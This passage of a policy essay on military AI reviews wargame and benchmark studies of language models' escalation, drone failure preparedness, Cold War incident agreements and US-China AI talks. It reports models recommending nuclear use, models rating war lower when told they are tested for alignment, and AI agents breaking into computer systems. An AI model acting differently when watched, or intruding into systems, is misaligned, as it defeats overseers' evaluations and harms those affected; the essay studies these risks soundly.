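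These studies do not show whether newer models escalate less. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 450 or higher in 86 percent of its games in Payne's study. Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, but Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97 percent of Touchent's English runs when its side was losing. Each result came from a different test, so the differences may not reflect changes in the models. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) included more recent models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but did not compare generations. Payne left that comparison to future work, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of his games with newer models.

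### What the tests leave out

Neither Payne nor Jensen and his colleagues had people do the same task as the models. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but no real leader has faced the rules of his simulation, and the human players in RAND's 2020 wargame also let a conflict escalate. Without that comparison, a model that recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of crises could be more or less aggressive than the officers it advises. Jensen and his colleagues want experts to answer the same scenarios, though they expect the experts to disagree sharply.

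The benchmark's answer options also omit some of the most useful responses to an accident, such as asking for more information or sending a private message. The researchers reran some prompts with a "None of the above" option to check for this problem. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis responses, but reviewers could match most of the alternatives the models proposed to a listed option with conditions attached. The problem was worse for arms control, where models rejected both options in 14 of 24 responses and proposed conditional cooperation each time. GLM-4.7's refusal to cooperate in 72 percent of the main arms control responses may therefore exaggerate its hostility.

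Common Dreams quotes a suggestion that AI models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". Human players know that a wargame is only a game, and may take risks they would avoid in office. A model, however, would receive a description of a real crisis as text, just as it does in a simulation. If it cannot tell a real crisis from a simulated one, its advice might resemble its play in these wargames.

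Playing a leader is also different from advising one. Payne gave his leaders personalities, and one was unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, so a model that played that part well would be aggressive. The differences between models persisted when they swapped sides, so the roles cannot fully explain the models' behavior. In the benchmark, models make a recommendation, which is closer to what a staff officer would want, but nobody had to decide whether to follow it.

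The effect of advice depends on how often people defer to it. Suppose that after 100 shots like the one at the cutter, officers on their own would strike back 5 times, while a model would recommend striking back 20 times. If officers followed the model in a third of cases and their own judgment in the rest, they would strike back about 10 times, twice as often as without the model. Automation bias makes some deference likely, but none of these studies measured how often people defer.

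### Using the results to set limits

A supporter of calibration could use such tests to choose a safer model and a safer way of using it. In the benchmark's crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different answers, so the choice of model matters. Asking the same question several times can also reduce the chance of acting on bad advice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of runs on some prompt, an officer who asks five times and accepts only a majority answer has about a 6 percent chance of receiving that advice. Repetition does not help when a model consistently gives bad advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

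These tests are also much quicker than sea trials. An armed force that adopts new models within 30 days of release, as the Pentagon intends, could rerun the whole benchmark on each one. But a military system adds its own instructions, documents and tools to a model. Jensen and his colleagues say such systems may behave differently from the models they tested and need separate evaluation.

A model may behave differently because it is being tested. Chupilkin had 20 models rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, varying the forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost between prompts. Across 12,800 ratings, adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. If an armed force approved models that scored below 10, the average model would pass only when told it was being tested.

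The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the ratings. That factor was the probability of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties for 12 of them with it, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. Chupilkin does not take this as evidence of deception. He tested only one very direct sentence, so it is unclear how much a model's behaviour changes when a prompt merely looks like a test. Evaluators can reduce the problem by leaving out such sentences and comparing several kinds of prompt, but they cannot be sure they have removed every clue that the scenario is a test.

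*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) claims that no method can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. Inspectors enforcing a Cold War missile treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. According to the paper, there is no equivalent measurement for AI models because research into their inner workings has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

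A failure rate measured on 76 crisis scenarios, like one from the drone's test missions, may not hold in a real crisis. This matters even if, as supporters of calibration can argue, they need only a rate and not a guarantee. GPT-5.2's results ranged from almost no nuclear use to certain launch as the task changed, which fits Danzig's doubts about such estimates. Benchmarks are more useful for ruling out uses of a model, since a single bad result can justify keeping it away from a particular task. A good result shows only that the model was restrained under the conditions tested.

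Armed forces could still use these models to study crises. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that refusing to use AI as an analytic tool would also be risky, because leaders would have to rely on narrower evidence. Running thousands of simulated crises might reveal a route to war that planners had missed, and people would have time to check it before anyone acted. Planners would need other evidence to judge how likely that route was, since a different model, deadline or language might have produced a different route.

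## Limiting the damage after a failure

Planners can prepare for the first hour of a crisis even if they cannot predict how it will develop. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson distinguishes governance, which makes a crisis caused by military AI less likely, from preparedness, which reduces the harm if one happens. The paper comes from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. It includes replies from American and Chinese participants.

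Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases. For the patrol drone, the initiation is the software fault, the action is the shot, the effect is the damage to the cutter and its crew, and the response is what the rival's government does next. If the response also uses AI, that AI may also fail and start the sequence again. Testing the software makes a fault less likely, limiting the drone's ammunition reduces the damage, and a prompt explanation may soften the response.

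Some measures both help prevent failures and limit the damage they cause. A record of the fault helps only after a system has fired by mistake, when it might prevent a crisis. Sisson sees no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any kind of AI crisis, which strengthens the case for preparedness. A state can do much of the preparation alone.

### Designing for failure

Suppose the drone cruises at 10 knots and nobody can stop it after a fault. It could reach any point within 120 nautical miles if it carried fuel for twelve hours, but only 40 if it carried fuel for four, an area one-ninth as large. But if its patrol area is an hour from port, a four-hour trip leaves only two hours on patrol, compared with ten on a twelve-hour trip. To keep one drone on patrol around the clock, the navy would need 48 hours of sailing a day instead of about 29. Random faults would therefore occur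 about two-thirds more often, though each would do less damage.

Limits on the damage a system can do are most reliable when they do not depend on the software that might fail. A malfunctioning drone will stop when it runs out of fuel, and a mechanical timer can cut power to its gun. Automated air defences also complete engagements by themselves only within narrow limits that a person has set in advance, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*.

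A military could program its armed drones to lock their guns and go home when the radio link fails, but a rival that learned of this rule could disarm the whole fleet with a jammer. No default is safe everywhere. A drone that stops in a shipping lane may cause a collision, and one that takes the shortest route home may cross closed waters. One compromise is to let permission to fire expire after two hours unless an officer renews it. A drone could then fight through a short period of jamming, but if it missed news of a ceasefire, it could keep firing for no more than two hours.

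Separating the drone from nuclear and early-warning networks keeps its mistakes from reaching officers who are watching for a nuclear attack. But those officers also lose its accurate reports, or get them late. A person who took four minutes to check each report before passing it on would use more than a tenth of the 30 minutes a president might have to respond to a missile attack.

Sun Chenghao, replying to Sisson, says that technically separating nuclear and conventional systems may be impractical, because many missiles, bombers and satellite channels serve both kinds of mission. This is a strong objection to separating whole arsenals, but a navy could still stop a patrol drone's classifications from feeding automatically into a warning system. It would also have to check whether they could reach that system indirectly. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to examine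 the conventional platforms, sensors and intelligence systems around nuclear command, as well as the command system itself.

Investigators need a drone's sensor data, software version, settings and orders to explain why it fired. Sun proposes an error log that sorts failures by type and impact, with regular reports on cases where a system's decisions differed sharply from what people expected. A 5-megabit-per-second video stream fills about 54 gigabytes a day, which is easy to store on board. Sending that much by satellite is harder and could reveal the drone's position, but an enemy who captured the drone could use data stored on board to find its weaknesses.

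If the log indicates a software fault, the navy may need to recall every drone that runs the software and restore an earlier version. That version may contain a weakness that the enemy has since discovered. If the whole fleet runs the same version, a recall could leave the strait unpatrolled. Running two versions would keep half the drones at sea, but the navy would have to test both, and they might share the same fault.

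The last safeguard is a way to work without AI. Staff must practise this to keep their skills, even though it lowers output. If an analyst handles 100 reports a shift with AI and 25 without it, working one shift in twenty by hand reduces total output by just under 4 percent. Staff also have to understand the fallback well. The John S. McCain collided with a tanker after its captain switched the steering to a backup mode that his crew did not fully understand.

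### Orders for the first hour

A drone's operator may report a mistaken shot to a squadron, which tells the fleet, which tells the defence ministry. If the report passes through six offices and each takes ten minutes, it reaches the foreign ministry an hour later, and the rival's ambassador may have raised the matter by then. A contingency plan can tell the operator to alert every office at the same time. It should also list the other units that use the same software, since they may be about to make the same mistake.

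Somebody must have the authority to stop all of those units. Suppose 20 drones are at sea when one fires on the cutter. A commander who accepts 5 wrong shots per 1,000 missions is treating one wrong shot as being as bad as 200 lost missions. Recalling the other 19 drones is worthwhile if the expected number of further wrong shots is above 19/200, or about 0.1. If the wartime limit is 30 per 1,000, the threshold rises to about 0.6. A duty officer cannot calculate this during a crisis, so the plan should set the rule beforehand. In peacetime, the rule could allow a fairly junior officer to halt the fleet but require a senior one to restart it. In war, that rule would encourage the enemy to stage incidents.

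It is unclear who would hold this authority over American drones. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, but two months later the Pentagon was still setting deadlines for its creation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Suppliers are unlikely to hold it, because the White House's June memorandum tells agencies to write contracts that prevent any company from disabling an AI system or materially changing it (Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*). This protects a navy from losing its weapons in a dispute with a contractor. However, a company that discovers a dangerous fault would have to persuade officials to act, so the plan should name an official it can call at any hour.

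The first public statement should come quickly, but early information is often wrong. On the day USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been descending outside its commercial corridor. The Navy's investigation found that the aircraft had been climbing inside the corridor. Corrections like this make later explanations harder to believe.

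After a friendly fire incident in 2026, Kuwait acknowledged the incident but left the details to an investigation, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. Most observers suspected a Patriot missile, but the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, so an early statement about the cause could easily have been wrong.

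The drone's owner could likewise confirm the shot, say it does not yet know the cause, announce that the other drones have stopped firing, and promise an update at a fixed time. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who also replies to Sisson, wants the United States and China to develop standard ways of communicating after an AI system has unintended effects. A navy can draft its own message before the two governments agree on a format.

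Military exercises usually begin with an enemy attack. An exercise in limiting the damage after a failure would be more useful if it began with a report that one's own drone had fired on a cutter and nobody knew why. Organisers could then measure how long staff took to halt the other drones and check whether their first statement was still accurate an hour later. They should also give staff some false information, because reports of a real error would probably contain some.

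*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, makes similar recommendations for the whole federal government. It proposes contingency plans for AI risks, so that officials can act faster, and regular tabletop exercises with companies and non-profit groups. It also recommends a permanent process for learning from incidents, and cooperation with other countries, including adversaries, on how to respond to incidents as they unfold.

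The report covers national security risks from AI in general, so some of its advice needs adapting for armed forces, which cannot describe their faults as openly as companies can. Its proposal for reviews after incidents seems especially useful for them, because military investigators have often avoided asking how a system was designed.

### Whether US forces have common rules for AI errors

CNN's sources said US forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets, according to The Maritime Executive. The official documents mostly support this, although they contain general rules.

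The most relevant document is the Pentagon's joint doctrine on targeting, which was revised in April 2026 but not published. Bloomberg obtained the text, and its account appears in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It says that decisions made with AI require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them. It also predicts systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. Such systems would make the guidelines more urgent.

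The doctrine includes a step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (The Decoder) reports that this step is optional and that it is unclear whether US forces used it before striking Iran. One of those strikes hit an elementary school and killed at least 168 children, according to Iranian state media. Nobody has publicly established whether AI contributed. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the kill chain.

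The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines for responsible AI stress verification and real-time monitoring. However, Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review of them, told NPR that they are a memo, not a department instruction, KJZZ reports. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan to implement responsible AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. The White House memorandum asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). That requirement would not have helped the analyst check a chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship's cargo.

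CNN's sources therefore seem to be right that there is no common procedure, though there are common principles. Individual commands may have their own procedures, and some of these may be secret. An essay in Lawfare, an online legal magazine, argues that the Pentagon has also scrapped earlier practices for limiting civilian harm. The new targeting doctrine contains new material on limiting such harm, so the Pentagon has not dropped the subject entirely, but few outsiders can read the doctrine, which makes it weak evidence of what units do.

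### The collision near Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3, an aircraft that collects signals intelligence, was flying about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan when two Chinese fighters intercepted it. One fighter and the EP-3 collided. The fighter crashed, and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control. He landed without permission at a military airfield on Hainan, while his crew destroyed as much secret equipment and data as they could. China detained the 24 Americans for 11 days.

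Each government publicly blamed the other before any investigation could have finished. China said the EP-3 had suddenly veered into the fighter, and the United States said Wang had flown dangerously close and hit the EP-3. After the crew came home, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the autopilot had been holding the aircraft straight and level, and showed a film of an earlier close interception. The film supported the American account of how Chinese pilots behaved, but it did not show the collision on 1 April.

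China demanded an apology. American officials first expressed "regret" and later said they were "sorry". On 11 April Ambassador Joseph Prueher delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss suffered by Wang's family and the Chinese people, and "very sorry" that the EP-3 had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. The letter did not accept blame for the collision. It said the full picture was still unclear and proposed a meeting on 18 April to discuss the causes.

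Chinese state media translated the letter's key phrase as *shenbiao qianyi*, an expression of deep apology, while American officials insisted that the letter was not an apology. Each government could therefore tell its public that it had not given in. The two governments never agreed on who was at fault. China returned the aircraft in pieces that July, asked for $1 million in costs and rejected an American offer of about $34,000.

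If software had been flying the EP-3, there would have been no American crew to detain, which might have made the dispute easier to settle. In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized a small American underwater drone, and China returned it five days later. But that incident, unlike the EP-3 collision, killed nobody. Without a crew, investigators of the collision would also have had fewer witnesses. Osborn, the EP-3's pilot, could describe what he had seen and done, but with a drone they would have had to rely on its records.

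China would also have held those records after the landing. Osborn's crew destroyed secrets by hand. A drone might erase its own memory to protect its secrets, but that would also erase the evidence that it had malfunctioned. Its owner could preserve that evidence by having the drone send a short record of its position, speed and commands to a safe place throughout the flight, although the transmissions could reveal its location.

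After a software fault in a drone, the hardest part would be reassuring the rival that it would not happen again. The two governments could leave the cause of the 2001 collision unsettled because few people thought every other EP-3 was about to have a similar collision. American surveillance flights resumed that May. After a software fault, the rival would have good reason to ask about every other drone running the same version, and a letter saying the full picture was unclear would make that question more urgent.

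### Whether good recovery makes people careless

A commander who knows that the navy can contain a mistake may test less or patrol closer to the rival, which could lead to more mistaken shots. If better recovery halves the harm from each mistaken shot, total harm still falls unless the number of those shots at least doubles. If recovery removes only 10 percent of the harm, an increase of about 11 percent in mistaken shots cancels the benefit. Carelessness is therefore a bigger worry with measures that reassure commanders but reduce harm only slightly.

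Research on road safety suggests that people do not always take more risks when they are better protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. But a 2003 study of seat belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found little evidence of this and concluded that the laws saved lives. Military commanders may be more likely than drivers to take extra risks, because a driver who does so can get hurt, while a commander who sends out an uncrewed boat is usually not at the scene.

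The Hainan settlement secured the crew's release but did not end the risky flying. In August 2014 a Chinese fighter rolled over the top of a US Navy patrol aircraft east of the island. Even a good recovery from an accident can leave its cause in place. The 2014 incident is not evidence that the settlement made the pilots careless, since both countries had strong reasons to continue their flights and interceptions anyway.

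Egan and colleagues expect preparation to encourage greater use of AI, which they consider a benefit. They argue that practised responses will stop a single setback from causing a panic that holds back American AI for years, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. Even when careful, greater use creates more opportunities for accidents, so its benefits have to be large enough to justify the added risk.

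A navy can reduce the temptation by setting its limit on wrong shots as if it had no recovery plan. The commander would still have to stay below 5 wrong shots per 1,000 missions, however well the navy had prepared to apologize for one. The navy could also make each command pay for the accidents it causes, but officers would then have a reason to hide small errors, which the navy needs to know about to find faults before they kill someone.

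## Working with adversaries to prevent and explain accidents

A navy can discipline its own commanders, but a rival fleet in the same strait can also cause accidents. If the navy's drones fire by mistake twice a year and the rival's less reliable drones do so six times, halving the navy's own errors would cut the total from eight to seven, while helping the rival halve its errors would cut it to five.

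Self-interest is enough to justify a navy helping a rival prevent accidents, because the navy's own ships are among the most likely victims of the rival's mistakes. But some help also makes the rival stronger. Better software for recognising warships, for example, prevents mistaken shots but also helps a drone sink the ships it is meant to attack. A rule that locks the drone's gun when its radio link fails makes it safer without adding to its power in battle.

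The United States has had to decide before which security technology to share with another nuclear power. After September 2001, it spent about $100 million, according to press accounts, helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. The money paid for things such as fences, detection equipment and training, but the United States did not hand over the coded locks it uses on its own warheads.

### The 1963 hotline and the 1972 rules at sea

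During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took roughly half a day to reach President Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. Written messages gave translators time to work and reduced the risk of mishearing.

In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet leaders would not think the United States was joining the war. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet and could watch what it did, which probably made the message easier to believe.

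A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. Each must also notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects and this could create such a risk. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open risk reduction centres, whose staff exchange notifications day and night.

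In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the carrier USS Essex. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set rules for encounters between the two countries' navies. Ships that shadow others must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Captains must signal their manoeuvres when ships are close, and pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each navy must also give a few days' warning of activities that endanger shipping, and the two meet every year to review incidents.

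According to a commonly quoted estimate, serious incidents between the US and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the mid-1970s. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement may not deserve all the credit, because relations between the two countries improved in the same years. Collisions also continued. A Soviet submarine hit the carrier USS Kitty Hawk in 1984, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where the governments disagreed about the right of passage. The agreement's rules could restrain reckless captains but could not settle that kind of dispute. Such rules would likewise do more to prevent collisions involving a patrol drone than to prevent a crisis over the drone entering closed waters.

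### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a similar arrangement since January 1998, when their defence ministers signed an agreement on maritime safety talks. *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (United Daily News, 2026) calls it the first confidence-building mechanism between the two armed forces. The two countries added a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014.

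China has tended to stop using these channels when relations worsen. American officials had trouble reaching Chinese officials after the 2001 collision near Hainan. In August 2022, China cancelled the maritime talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, Chinese officials refused American calls about it.

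One explanation, from Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, is that junior Chinese officers have little freedom to take the initiative with Americans, and nobody wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". If she is right, a better phone line would not help, because even a perfect message from the drone's owner within ten minutes of the shot at the cutter might reach an officer with no authority to discuss it.

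Routine talks between the American and Chinese militaries have recovered. Officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed how well both sides had followed the rules for encounters and agreed on topics for 2027. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for their annual meeting on crisis communication and discussed adding channels. These meetings give a navy a regular chance to complain about a rival's drones or explain its own, but they are little guide to whether anyone would answer the phone in the first hour of a crisis.

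### Rules for machines

The 1972 rules assume that a sailor will read and apply them. Much of the text relies on judgement, for example about what distance is safe, and a programmer has to turn that judgement into a number. In a 2021 CNAS paper on AI and international stability, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre adapt the idea behind the rules to weapons that follow a program. They propose an autonomous incidents agreement, under which states would settle how their uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near one another. Drones from two navies that meet head-on will pass safely if they all turn right, but they may steer into each other if one navy's drones turn right and the other's turn left, even though both programs work. The navies could fix this by exchanging one line of their instructions, without revealing anything about their weapons.

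Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems so that others know when no person is steering. A light on the patrol drone's mast might stop the cutter's captain from treating an odd turn as a threat. But he could also infer from it that the drone is easy to provoke or steal, and its owner could switch the light on to make a deliberate act look like an accident. States could also agree to keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas. A rival can check this more easily than whether a light is being used honestly, because it only has to see whether the drones are there.

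For nuclear forces, the two authors suggest that states commit to strict human control over launch decisions and rule out nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles. More general measures include talks between scholars and between officers, codes of conduct, and openness about how each armed force tests its systems. A state can take some of these steps alone. For instance, publishing its testing rules shows a rival that it takes accidents seriously, although the rival learns little about whether anyone follows them.

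Horowitz and Scharre argue in part that software makes armed forces harder to judge. Rivals can count ships but not a program's capabilities, so each may misjudge the other's strength. Horowitz and Scharre admit that AI could also have the opposite effect by improving intelligence, and they are modest about their own foresight. Around 1900, governments correctly saw the danger of poison gas and air attack, but they often wrote rules that did not fit the weapons as they developed, and restraint frequently collapsed once war began. This history is a reason to prefer simple rules of conduct, which can survive a change of software, over rules about particular designs.

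### What a hotline message is worth

Once the drone has fired, its owner wants the rival to believe that nobody ordered the shot. A message saying so helps less if the rival would also be likely to receive it after a deliberate attack. Let p be the probability the rival initially assigns to an accident, and let a and b be the chances of receiving the message after an accident and after an attack. By Bayes' rule, the rival's probability of an accident after receiving the message is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

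If the rival initially puts p, the probability that the shot was an accident, at 50 percent, a denial raises it only to 54 percent, because governments deny having ordered a shot after perhaps 95 percent of accidents but also after perhaps 80 percent of attacks. Evidence of a fault raises p much more. The owner might hand over part of the drone's log, let the rival's engineers examine the gun, and bring its other drones home. If evidence of that quality follows 90 percent of accidents and 20 percent of attacks, it raises p from 50 to 82 percent.

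| What the rival receives | Chance after an accident | Chance after an attack | Belief in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| No denial | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Evidence of a fault | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| No such evidence | 10% | 80% | 11% |

Silence lowers a rival's belief that the shot was an accident by more than a denial raises it. When an innocent government would be expected to call, failing to call cuts that belief from 50 percent to 20. A new channel therefore gives each side a way to explain accidents but also obliges it to do so, because the other side will notice if it doesn't. The result also depends on how tense relations already are. If the rival initially sees only a 20 percent chance that the shot was an accident, a denial raises that to 23 percent, while the evidence raises it to 53.

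A government can make its denials more credible by building a reputation for honesty. If it expected a lie to ruin the channel for years, it might deny only 40 percent of its deliberate attacks. A denial would then raise an adversary's belief that an attack was not deliberate from 50 to 70 percent. Governments therefore have a reason to use a channel often and for small matters, so that each side has a record of the other's statements to check.

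Explaining an accident can achieve little on its own. In February 2023, China said that its balloon was a civilian airship that wind had blown off course. American officials did not believe it was civilian, but some later came to think that wind probably had pushed it off its planned route. Although that part of China's account may have been true, it did little to calm the dispute at the time.

India did somewhat better, though slowly, after it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022. It took two days to acknowledge the launch, even though the two armies had a hotline. At first it blamed a technical malfunction, but in August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedures. Punishing officers is harder for a government that is lying than issuing a statement, so the dismissals were better evidence that the launch was an accident. But they came five months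 later, and Pakistan had to decide how to respond without them, though waiting was easier because nobody had died.

### From nuclear decisions to an incident channel

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account that Lonergan quotes. The agreement did not cover conventional weapons, or the sensors and software that inform a nuclear decision.

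The two countries' economic officials took the next step. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited the White House, and the Americans proposed a dialogue that could also be used to report AI incidents. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had already held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

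The presidents then met in Washington. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But late on 25 September the White House published a list of outcomes that included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". According to the Chinese account, the two countries could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse. It also included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control", which is broader and much vaguer than the 2024 sentence.

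CNN published its story about the misidentified Chinese ship on 18 September, just before Bessent and He met, but no public source shows that the near miss led to the channel. The military had called off the boarding months earlier. Accounts of the agreement usually cite instead AI agents that broke into computer systems, including those of OpenAI. The channel might not have helped with the ship, since the Americans did not know they had an AI error to report until they were about to act on it.

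In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, which draws on the official text, adds that he said each country would use the channel to notify the other of serious incidents involving its own super intelligence models.

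That wording fits a chatbot or an AI agent better than the patrol drone, whose software may be a ship classifier that nobody would call a super intelligence model. The administration uses the term for AI in general, so the drone might still qualify. But the officials who lead the dialogue run a treasury and trade talks, so a naval officer whose cutter is on fire would probably turn to the military channels first.

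### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and a person must take part before either country launches a "major military operation".

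The first rule would forbid a drone that had lost its radio link from choosing a target, because firing is a military decision and no person would be involved in it. The second would allow the drone to choose, unless a single shot counts as a major action. The third would hardly restrain the drone, since an officer launched the patrol. It would also permit the whole exchange between two fleets of automatic boats, once someone had sent them out.

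Chinese accounts contain none of the three. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi told Trump that the countries should cooperate to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". Rediff (2026) reports this alongside Bessent's version. In Xinhua's account, Xi proposed this, while in Bessent's, both men accepted it, and only Bessent's mentions military action. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account also names no limits on military systems. The article raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once.

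No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Nobody has defined "major" either. The safest reading is that the presidents discussed human control and that Bessent gave the American understanding of what they said. China may share that understanding but has not publicly committed to it.

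Even an unwritten understanding could be useful if it affected orders. A Chinese or American officer who wanted to keep a person in the loop could cite it against a colleague who wanted more speed, although an officer who wanted more machine autonomy could cite the third version just as easily.

### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that China and the United States had confirmed their second AI dialogue for 27 November and that preparations were part of the trade consultations. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin, which published Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the dialogue as due that month.

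No public report seems to confirm that the meeting took place. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. The White House had said November, but United Daily News reports that the agreed deadline was the end of the year, so a delay would not necessarily break a promise to China.

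It is also unclear whether the channel works. On 10 November Bessent spoke of it as something the two countries were still creating. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* predicted that the two sides would settle the details within days. Neither government has since published them, and nobody has publicly described a message sent through the channel. An armed force would be unwise to count on the channel in a crisis plan until someone does.

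### Red lines and a shared definition

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University made more specific proposals in September, shortly before the Washington summit, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Both took part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. The Straits Times published a Reuters summary of their proposals.

Sisson wants only people to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the attack. If both states kept this rule, and each knew the other did, the victim would know that no machine had permission to start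 such an attack alone. That might make it easier to believe the attack was an accident, but a victim who trusted the rule might instead conclude that a person had ordered it.

Jiang proposes red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and extra protection for energy, finance and health care. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen understanding suggest that the definition is the most urgent of Jiang's proposals. A definition might require that a named officer see each target and have at least a minute to reject it. The navies could then argue about whether a minute is enough, which would be more useful than arguing about whether they both favour human control.

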